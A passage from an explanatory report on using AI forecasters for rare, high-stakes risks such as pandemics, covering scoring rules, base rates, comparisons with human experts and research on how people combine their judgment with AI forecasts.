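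Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring with CRPS, the logarithmic score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. A tester can also score only the extremes, but must choose the range in advance. *DeepLévy* (2026), which forecasts volatile series such as COVID-19 cases, uses a version of CRPS that counts only the regions below the forecast's own 10th percentile and above its 90th. A forecaster could cheat this score by putting half the probability on zero cases and half on a billion, which would get a perfect score for any outcome in between.

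Scoring only the disasters that happened is even worse. If a ministry reviewed only outbreaks that passed 20,000 cases, a forecaster who always predicted more than 20,000 would look best. Lee and colleagues avoid this by selecting their rare-event questions according to true probability before drawing any outcome, which is possible only in a simulation.

A scoring rule can also count underestimates more heavily. Squared error does the reverse for small risks. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 10% gets a penalty 100 times as large as a forecast of 0.1%, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose the penalty

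∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*,

where *q* is the true probability and *p* the forecast. A larger *α* makes underestimates more costly, and a small positive *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the forecast is zero. With *α* = 2 and *ε* close to zero, the 0.1% forecast gets a penalty almost five times as large as the 10% forecast. They designed the rule for estimating how often a language model produces a rare output, where researchers can establish the true probability. For a real pandemic, a ministry has only the outcome, so it would again need a very large number of questions.

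### Floors and ceilings

Some builders limit their bots' probabilities to a range such as 2% to 98%, which protects against overconfidence. Raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2% improves the logarithmic score by 3.0 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.019 if it doesn't. The 2% floor therefore improves the average score if events that the bot puts at 0.1% happen more than about 0.64% of the time.

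A floor that helps in a tournament can be useless for decisions. With a 2% minimum, every risk exceeds the ministry's 1% threshold, so the ministry can no longer use the forecast to choose which cities to protect. Floors also inflate the combined risk across many forecasts. If a bot gives each of 100 countries a 2% chance of an independent outbreak, that implies an 87% chance of at least one, even if there was no reason to expect any. If models already overestimate rare events, as they did in the simulations, a floor increases the overestimate.

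Limits on quantities are easier to justify. An outbreak can't infect more people than live in the country, so enforcing that limit would remove the most absurd forecasts. But the limit may be far above any plausible outbreak, and prices have no natural limit during hyperinflation.

### Base rates and chains of events

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues calculated one by averaging the results of the same kind of question in other games. No model beat this base rate on events with chances between 5% and 95%. On quantities, the best model's error was almost six times that of a forecast that added the average change from other games. The models had not seen those games, so this comparison shows the value of past cases more than poor reasoning by the models. In the city simulator, though, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate.

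A ministry should therefore give an AI the base rate, or at least compare the AI's forecast with it. But history provides far fewer cases than a simulator. If a kind of disaster hasn't happened in 100 years, its annual chance could still be as high as about 3%. For dangerous AI, there are almost no past cases from which to calculate a base rate, and nobody can yet check experts' estimates of that risk either.

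The ministry could instead break a rare event into more common steps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an animal virus infects people this year, then a 10% chance that it spreads between them. If it spreads, there is a 25% chance that it reaches several countries, and then a 20% chance that it kills a million people. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. Each step is easier to check than the final disaster. A tester needs only about 80 questions to distinguish a 20% chance from a 2% one, compared with about 2,000 to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Parulekar and Liu use the same idea inside a language model, where they can generate new samples from each intermediate stage, but a ministry can't rerun real events from the point where a virus begins to spread.

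Errors also multiply. If the estimate for every step is 1.5 times too high, the final probability is about five times too high. The later steps are conditional forecasts, which AI systems have tended to make badly. Lee and colleagues gave models one fact about a game's future. Most models moved their forecasts in the right direction when the fact mattered. But they moved them by about 17 percentage points on average, while the true probabilities changed by about 7, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

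A chain also covers only the route someone thought of. The chain above starts with an animal virus, so it leaves out a laboratory accident. Even if all four probabilities are right, 0.1% is too low for the total risk of a new virus killing a million people.

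## Comparisons with subject experts on the same risks

A biosafety specialist would probably have noticed that the chain left out laboratory accidents. It is hard to say whether such knowledge makes experts better forecasters than AI, because most contests compare AI with skilled generalists such as Metaculus' Pros.

Four projects include subject experts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* compared language models with investors at picking successful ventures. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared simulated expert panels with real ones, mostly on cyberattacks. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compared political scientists' forecasts about American democracy with those of AI systems and the Metaculus community. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared experts with superforecasters on global catastrophes but had no AI entrants.

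| Subject | Experts | AI forecasters | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 3 investors | About 20 models | All 30 |
| Cyberattacks and ice sheets | Panels from three earlier studies | Panels simulated by 2 models | None for the risks themselves |
| Threats to US democracy | 568 political scientists | 3 systems | None of the 6 shared questions by August 2026 |
| Global catastrophes | 89 experts | None | 38 of 172, all short-term |

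When the outcome is unknown, a study can measure only whether AI and experts agree, and they may agree on a wrong answer. Only the venture tournament has expert forecasts, AI forecasts and a full set of outcomes, but it covers crowdfunding rather than high-stakes risks.

### Investors against language models

In autumn 2025 the researchers took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked which would raise the most. They posted every prediction online before anyone knew the results. Each model read two 500-word summaries at a time and predicted which project would raise more, in 870 comparisons that covered every pair in both orders. Three investors ranked the projects on paper, on camera and without a search engine. All three were students or recent graduates of a leading American business school and had previously worked in fields such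 as banking and venture capital. The study also pooled the choices of 346 managers, who made three comparisons each.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the pooled managers scored 0.19. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063). Comparing the best of about 20 models with the best of three people, both picked after the results were known, also favors the models. Some of the models' skill was probably real, because those that did well tended to do well again on a second batch of 26 projects. Gemini put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The paper is inconsistent about the best investor's figure, giving 67% in the results and roughly 60% in the introduction.

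The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the top five raised about 88% of the total. The managers' overall ranking was barely better than chance, but the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five. The best investor's five raised 50% of that amount. A ministry has a similar problem when it has to pick out one catastrophe among many minor outbreaks.

Crowdfunding differs from pandemic risk, though, because a campaign ends within weeks and the public decides the result. The investors and the models worked from the same summaries, which GPT-5 had written without the product's name, the backers' comments or the money raised so far. The investors couldn't phone the founder or try the product. The study is decent evidence that a good model can judge short written descriptions at least as well as a few investors can. That ability would help a ministry sort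 hundreds of brief outbreak reports, but we can't infer much from the study about how the model would compare with an epidemiologist who can call the hospital.

### Simulated experts on cyberattacks

Some risk estimates cannot be checked against a single outcome. A security agency may want to know how likely an attacker of a given skill is to break into a regional hospital, but one successful attack is compatible with almost any probability. Risk analysts often use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts separately write down their estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. Three rounds typically take three to four months. One assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years.

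Lorenz and Fritz gave every role in the panel to a language model. Five copies play different experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each copy gets the same evidence and gives an estimate, a range and its reasons. Another copy summarises the arguments for higher and lower values, and the five then revise their estimates. The panel's answer is usually the mean or median of the final estimates.

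To test the panels on questions with known answers, Lorenz and Fritz used three benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one success rate at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the benchmark. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The estimates were also well calibrated. Among estimates of similar size, the average was typically within 1.6 to 4.1 points of the average true rate. The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty, as their stated ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time.

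Part of that high correlation is easy to achieve. Success rates on the benchmark BountyBench differ so much between finding, exploiting and fixing a flaw that guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. The panels reached 0.95 and 0.97 overall, but only about 0.71 within a type of task. Most of their remaining skill came from recognising the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the agents' and benchmarks' names, the correlations within a type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30.

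So the panels could mainly rank AI models by ability. The risk from ransomware also depends on how many criminals attempt attacks, how well hospitals defend themselves and how often victims pay, none of which the benchmarks measure. The proxy tests also used a single round of estimates, so they can't show whether discussion between the simulated experts helps. Lorenz and Fritz would reject the method if it failed any of the tests, but they don't treat passing them all as proof that an estimate of the real risk is right.

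They also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker is to produce working malware with help from AI systems of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by only 5.0 percentage points on average. The two panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the other one, and nobody knows which panel was more accurate.

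In a study of ransomware, the simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts, such as the number of attackers. They also put the typical ransom too low. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 from those who do. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started by multiplying the two, which gives $165,000, although the question was about the payment alone. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. They found the problem by investigating a gap between the AI's answers and the humans', so without a human panel the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.

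The third study was about melting ice sheets. The human experts' median estimate was that, under strong warming, the ice sheets would add 120 millimetres to sea level by 2050, while the estimate from both simulated panels was about 65. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made since the human study, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by a further 11–28%. The AI's estimates may have been too low from the start, or the experts' figures, published in 2019, may be out of date.

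Simulating five experts with one model also adds less variety than it seems to. In the ransomware study, estimates from different experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after discussion, while estimates from the same expert played by different models differed by 4.8 and 4.4 points. A security agency could therefore have several models draft the hundreds of estimates that a detailed risk model needs, and have its experts concentrate on those where the models' estimates differ. The experts should also check a random sample of the rest, because both models made the ransom mistake.

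### Political scientists on threats to democracy

Bright Line Watch has surveyed political scientists about American democracy since 2017. In July 2026, 568 of them forecast six events that the Metaculus community, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch also forecast. Political scientists' past forecasts were too pessimistic, so Bright Line Watch used their record to correct the new ones.

The groups gave similar forecasts for some events. All of them put the chance that the president would suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, in 2027 or 2028 at between 4% and 11%. They disagreed more about whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the 2026 elections. The corrected expert forecast was 14% and the Metaculus forecast was 17%, while the AI forecasts ranged from 26% to 42%. Metaculus gave a 45%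 chance that the president or another official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027 or 2028, while the experts and the AI systems gave between 11% and 24%. Some of these differences may reflect news that came out between forecasts, since Bright Line Watch took Mantic's from 16 June and Metaculus' from 11 August.

Four of the six events concern 2027 and 2028, so their outcomes are still unknown. Press reports since the November elections don't settle the question about conceding. Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) quoted a report in *Wired* that election deniers appeared to be accepting defeat. Eight days later, Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quoted the *New York Times* as suggesting that failing to concede may be more frequent than ever, with a Senate race in Alaska still too close to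 call. Neither passage gives the number of refusals in competitive races for governor or senator. If the answer is no, the Brier scores on this question will be 0.02 for the experts and 0.14 for the median AI forecast of 37%. If it is yes, the scores will be 0.74 and 0.40.

Bright Line Watch follows 39 possible threats to democracy through questions on Metaculus, most of which it didn't put to the experts. One question was whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 7% chance, while Preseen gave it 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because it had already happened. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress within six months of leaving active duty, which met the criteria. FutureSearch also found a government contract that met the criteria for another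 question, to which Metaculus forecasters had given a 13% chance. Metaculus then resolved both questions as yes.

These were discoveries about the past rather than forecasts, and the AI systems also made mistakes about the past. On four other questions, Preseen or FutureSearch gave a high probability because of evidence that Bright Line Watch considered insufficient. For example, Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would no longer have its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus gave 3%. Much of the disagreement between AI and Metaculus was about past events. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.30 on questions about 2025 and 2026, but 0.88 on questions about 2027 and 2028, for which no past event could count. A ministry could use AI to search for events its staff have missed, as long as someone who knows the subject checks what it finds.

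### Experts and superforecasters on catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had no AI entrants, but it is relevant to whether a good short-term record should give any forecaster authority over long-term risks. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting existential and catastrophic risks. The organisers encouraged them to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. Both groups' views changed little over the four months of discussion.

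Thirty-eight of the 172 questions have since resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So these experts, unlike the specialists in Tetlock's early work, were clearly more accurate than informed amateurs.

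Although the two groups tied overall, their accuracy differed by subject. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. A ministry choosing between experts and good forecasters would need results for its own subject, and 38 questions spread over several subjects can't provide them.

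Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, which is the most important result for AI. Knowing which of these participants had good short-term records didn't help identify whose long-term estimates to trust. There is no obvious reason it would help more with an AI that matches superforecasters on questions a few months ahead. The evidence is limited because 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which pushes correlations towards zero. Still, a government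 that replaced its experts on nuclear war because of an AI's tournament results would be relying on a link between short-term accuracy and long-term judgment that nobody has found even in people.

The institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled pandemic risk also used a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, and its central question, how much AI changes the risk, is even harder to score. The answer is the difference between the chance of a pandemic with AI and the chance without it, and only one of those situations will occur. An AI forecaster could therefore be compared with such a panel only by how closely their forecasts agreed. Similarly, many forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) assume a particular scenario for AI progress and can't be checked if that scenario doesn't happen.

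A government that prefers experts to AI on such questions still has to decide which experts to believe. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions about AI risk from the same data.

### Knowledge that a score leaves out

Experts may also know things that nobody has published. An epidemiologist might have heard that a district hospital has stopped sending samples to the laboratory, so a fall in confirmed cases there is not reassuring. In principle, such knowledge improves an expert's score by making her forecasts more accurate, but many tests exclude it. The venture tournament gave everyone the same summaries. Metaculus cancelled one of Bright Line Watch's questions, about mergers approved after political donations, partly because answering it required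 nonpublic information. An AI could also use what the epidemiologist knows, so her advantage lasts only while the ministry can't or won't share it with the AI.

Causal models are another contribution that accuracy scores mostly don't measure. The CDC's Ebola model gave three probabilities, one for each level of isolation. At most one of these could be checked against the outcome, but a ministry needs all three to see how much isolation would achieve. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that decision-makers who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Simulated panels can produce estimates for many policies at very low cost, but none of the four projects tested whether such estimates of a policy's effect are accurate.

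AI can already spot some badly posed questions. The simulated experts in the ransomware study misread an ambiguous question, but Preseen and FutureSearch helped expose the faults in the merger question by citing past mergers that might already have met its criteria. When Metaculus looked into those mergers, it found that the question misstated the roles of the two government agencies involved. The question was cancelled, so the two systems' scores don't reflect this contribution.

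Someone also has to notice a new kind of danger before anyone can forecast it. People chose the questions in all four projects, so none tested whether AI would have thought of the right ones. Experts overlook dangers too. To find out who overlooks more, a ministry could ask its epidemiologists and an AI each year to list, separately, threats that nobody is yet monitoring. A few years later, it could count how many threats on each list had proved real and how many had been false alarms.

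## Experiments on people who use AI forecasts

If an epidemiologist notices a danger that the AI missed, a ministry can use that warning only if an official can overrule the AI. But that official can also reject a correct forecast. Psychologists argued about this trade-off in the 1950s, when the alternative to expert judgment was a simple formula.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend. In the first, a clinician considers everything known about the prisoner and forms a judgment. In the second, a formula with fixed weights combines a few facts, such as age and number of past offences. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies Meehl reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Later reviews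 mostly found the same. A 2006 review of 56 years of research, cited in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), found statistical methods about 13% more accurate in its most rigorous set of studies.

A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a clinician may not. Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. For example, if it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. In later research, though, people who were free to overrule a formula tended to see too many such exceptions.

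Meehl's research is the oldest evidence for replacing experts. It applies best when there are many similar cases, past patterns still hold, and outcomes arrive soon enough to correct the formula. Parole decisions roughly meet these conditions, unlike pandemics. A language model also differs from Meehl's formulas because nobody fitted it to past outbreaks and it may change its answer when someone rewords the question. His research therefore gives much stronger support for using an AI to forecast next month's case counts, if it has a long record of doing so, than for using one to judge the risk from an unknown virus.

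### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, so the typical person with AI beat about 70% of those without. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52) than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

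The researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), in that earlier work, when the person was more accurate than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone. When the AI was more accurate, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The best bots are now about as accurate as Metaculus' Pros and more accurate than the general public, so an official with no particular forecasting skill would probably make the bots' forecasts worse by overruling them.

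That is an inference from experiments in fields as varied as medicine, programming and creative work. AI agents also selected the papers for *AutoAnalysis* and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

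People may also do badly with AI because experiments rarely let them learn when to trust it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the 74 studies behind the 2024 result. Only 10 told participants the right answers. When participants saw both the AI's explanations and the right answers, they outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. When they saw explanations but no answers, they did worse by 0.31 (interval 0.11 to 0.48).

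No study varied feedback within a single experiment, so something else could explain the difference. It is also unclear whether the result applies to large language models, according to *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), idw's press release on the research. If it does, people who use AI to judge rare risks are at a disadvantage. An official who reads an AI's explanation of why the chance of a pandemic this year is 1% gets no useful feedback, because a year without a pandemic is almost no evidence of whether 1% was right.

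### An assistant with deliberate faults

An early forecasting experiment shows how a bad assistant can help individuals and still harm a group. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six questions, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Each person was randomly assigned one of three chatbots. Two ran GPT-4 Turbo, one instructed to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third, given to the control group, ran a much weaker model instructed not to forecast.

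People's errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the faulty one. This is surprising because the faulty assistant's own forecasts were much worse. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant. A question about the Bitcoin network's computing power may explain the result. Many people's answers were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of Bitcoin, and the faulty assistant's high forecasts happened to raise them. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the faulty one by 29%.

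Schoenegger and colleagues also calculated the median forecast of each group, as a ministry might with a panel of officials. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecast had an average error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the faulty one. So the faulty assistant made the typical person more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group. This is probably because people in the control group made large mistakes in different directions, which mostly cancelled out, while the faulty assistant pushed everyone's forecasts in the same direction. The evidence is weak, because with the Bitcoin question included, the faulty assistant's group had the most accurate median. Still, a ministry should watch for this problem if its officials all use the same AI. It may not know that they do, since people often consult AI privately, as Spiro points out.

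The experiment can't show whether AI is better than no AI, because the control group had a chatbot too. It also didn't test whether people improved on what the good assistant would have forecast alone. The researchers expected any human contribution to be temporary if AI follows the course of chess. People could still improve on a computer's chess play between 1994 and 2004, but were much weaker than the machines after that.

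### Too much trust and too little

For yes-or-no decisions, *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Adding a language model's written analysis of each case did not significantly change either measure, so longer explanations may not correct misplaced trust.

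These definitions don't suit probabilities, since a 20% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. Researchers can instead measure how much weight a person gives to advice, in the same sense as the weights in a mixed forecast. An official who starts at 60%, sees an AI forecast of 20% and settles on 50% has given it a weight of 0.25.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in an online game in which 69 people made forecasts for a city. Players gave a weight of about 0.65 to advice from an organisation's AI, and about 0.55 to advice from a personal AI or a human expert. The differences were well within the margin of error. In an earlier experiment, reanalysed in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people also responded similarly to advice whether it was labelled as human or AI. Neither result suggests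 that people generally distrust AI advice.

The bigger problem may be that people don't adjust their trust enough to how good the AI is. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) tested AI advice on pension investments and found that most people moved in the recommended direction but kept considerable weight on their own first choice. It also cites research in which the weight people gave an algorithm's forecast depended only weakly on how informative the forecast was. Someone who gives every AI about half the weight will rely too much on a poor one and too little on an excellent one.

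Even a perfectly rational official may struggle to use an AI whose accuracy she doesn't know. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove when she can be sure of gaining from it. She must first be confident that its forecasts track the truth to some minimum degree. If its errors are unrelated to hers, or tend to go in the opposite direction, she can safely move a little towards its forecast. If its errors tend to go in the same direction as hers, she can be sure of gaining only if that tendency is weak, and the more accurate she already is, the weaker it has to be.

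In real forecasting data, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction. Asking a model to focus on what others might have missed reduced these shared errors but didn't reliably remove them. A good epidemiologist may therefore be sensible to ignore an untested AI, but she has less reason to ignore it once it has a record on similar questions.

### People who copy, confirm or argue

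*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study of how people use AI to forecast live Polymarket questions. Participants worked in teams of three, with or without a language model, and each made their own forecasts. Ming then sorted the participants who had AI into three groups by how they had used it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
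|---|---|---|
| Market price | | 0.035 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 0.055 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by always answering 50%. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their first guess instead of challenging it. Many officials with a veto would probably do the same, forming a view and then looking to the AI's forecast for support.

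The nine people who argued with the AI did almost as well as the market. But Ming doesn't report blocking access to market prices, and anyone who copied them would have got nearly the same score. The groups are also tiny, and Ming did not assign people to them at random. The average error for all 42 people with AI, which doesn't depend on how they were grouped, was about 0.136. That is slightly lower than the error for people without AI, but more than twice the error of the AI alone. In this study, a ministry would have got much better forecasts by using the models' answers directly.

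### The hybrid confirmation tree

A ministry can also limit the damage from bad vetoes by requiring two people to agree on them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple procedure for yes-or-no questions:

1. One person and the AI answer separately.
2. If they agree, the ministry accepts that answer.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

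If an epidemiologist predicts that cases will pass 20,000 and the AI predicts that they won't, a second epidemiologist chooses between the two forecasts. The AI's forecast therefore stands unless two people reject it, and at least one person always agrees with the final forecast.

If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

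*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m*.

If people are right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, combining their judgments gives the right answer 82.6% of the time. That beats both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people, which would be right 78.4% of the time. A second person is needed only when the first disagrees with the AI, which happens 38% of the time. Each question therefore takes an average of 1.38 human judgments, compared with 2.42 for a majority vote in which the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

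Letting two people overrule an AI when they agree stops helping once the AI is accurate enough. When two people with 70% accuracy independently agree, they are right 84.5% of the time, so letting them overrule an AI that is right 90% of the time does more harm than good. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they are right even less often when they agree.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on answers that people and AI had already given. Two of their six datasets concerned geopolitical and other public events. One came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a contest run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, and the other from ForecastBench.

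| | Hybrid Forecasting Competition | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 52 | 422 |
| People | 111 online workers | 500 members of the public |
| AI | Statistical models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market prices |
| Gain in accuracy over a majority vote of three people | 10.4 percentage points | 4.5 percentage points |
| 95% interval | 8.4 to 12.3 | 2.8 to 6.3 |

In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the procedure needed 28% fewer human judgments than a majority vote. Across all six datasets, which also covered skin cancer, faked videos and reoffending, it needed between 28% and 44% fewer. A ministry that currently asks only one person would need more human judgments, because it would sometimes have to ask a second person.

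The AI alone was more accurate than the procedure in all six datasets. So these results support adding AI to a panel of people, but not adding people to the AI if accuracy is all that matters. The people in the two forecasting datasets were amateurs, though, and better forecasters might help more. Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI. In theory, the procedure can beat both the people and the AI when they are about equally accurate, but only if they make different mistakes. Wilson found that Pros and the best bots were about equally accurate, but by 2026 the two teams' forecasts had become very similar.

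Converting forecasts to yes-or-no answers also discards information. A 51% forecast counts the same as a 99% one, and a 1% risk of a pandemic counts as a no. A ministry that would act on a pandemic risk above 1% should ask whether the risk exceeds 1%, not whether a pandemic will happen. If it has usable probabilities from both human and AI forecasters, it should normally average them rather than convert them to yes or no.

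The ministry can adapt the procedure for warnings by lowering the probability at which the AI's forecast counts as a yes. At the extreme, the forecast always counts as a yes, and the warning stands unless both people reject it. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms but fewer missed outbreaks, which is useful when a missed outbreak does far more harm than a false alarm.

### Reasons to keep people that don't depend on accuracy

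If a government closes a border because of an AI's forecast and the outbreak never comes, someone has to answer for it. Berger and colleagues give accountability as a main reason for keeping a person in the process, and cite the European Union's AI Act and professional guidelines that call for it. But an official who approves whatever the AI produces has responsibility without much control. A minister could instead decide in advance which AI to use and at what probability to act, and be accountable for that rule without a human veto on every forecast.

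Someone also has to decide how to act on the forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes retail research in which AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered sales. Similarly, a health ministry that judged its AI only by forecast accuracy and the amount of vaccine wasted could overlook shortages.

Harford argues that the work of forecasting has value beyond the number it produces. He compares it to writing an essay, where someone who gets a language model to do the writing may get an excellent text but misses the thinking involved in drafting and redrafting. Scenario planning likewise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. He also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

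This is a good argument for having officials make forecasts, but it doesn't require the ministry to act on those forecasts. The epidemiologists could work through an outbreak scenario every few months while the ministry uses the AI's probabilities for day-to-day decisions. It may still be hard to get people to make their own forecasts once they can use the AI's. Ming gave 30 more people a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Those who would otherwise have copied its answers scored 0.149, no better than people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction about 1 or 2 out of 10.

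Skills may also fade without use. An epidemiologist who has spent five years approving AI forecasts may be unable to make a good one during an outage, or to recognise the rare case when the AI is badly wrong. The hybrid confirmation tree depends on the same skill, since its second person is useful only if she can judge the question without the AI. Such a loss of skill is plausible, but the evidence for it in forecasting is very weak. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their results don't establish how working with AI affects skill retention. In Ming's study of seven volunteers, those who copied the AI showed less of a brain signal that some researchers link to mental effort. A few sessions with seven people can't show a lasting loss of skill, so a ministry worried about this should test its staff without AI once or twice a year.

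### The cost of delay and inconsistent overruling

Keeping people involved costs money and can cause delays that lead to deaths. Alexander says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. If cases double every week, a ministry that waits two weeks for a second opinion will face four times as many cases. Some human checks are faster, and two epidemiologists on call could apply the hybrid confirmation tree within an hour. Waiting is easiest to justify when the decision is hard to reverse and the outbreak is growing slowly.

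Inconsistent overruling is harder to notice. If an official moves each AI forecast up or down by 10 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the outcome, the expected Brier score gets worse by 0.10², or 0.01. That is about four times the improvement that Tiwari and colleagues got by adding AI forecasts to existing ones. The official may remember the times she was right to intervene and never learn that her changes made the forecasts worse overall.

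The ministry can check this by saving the AI's forecast, the official's revised forecast and her reason for the change, then comparing the two forecasts' scores on the questions where she intervened. It could also ask her to name a fact that the AI didn't have, like Meehl's broken leg. If the fact isn't confidential, she can give it to the AI and run the forecast again. Sometimes the AI will then change its forecast enough that she no longer needs to overrule it.

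## Forecasts that change the outcome, and events that AI itself drives

Comparing the AI's forecasts with an official's revisions is fair only if the outcome doesn't depend on which forecast the ministry used, and often it does. An AI's warning may look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm, as may have happened with the CDC's Ebola projections.

The use of AI can also change the thing being forecast, as it does with progress in AI research. Past events are then a poor guide to the future, even if nobody publishes a forecast.

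### Announcements that move the odds

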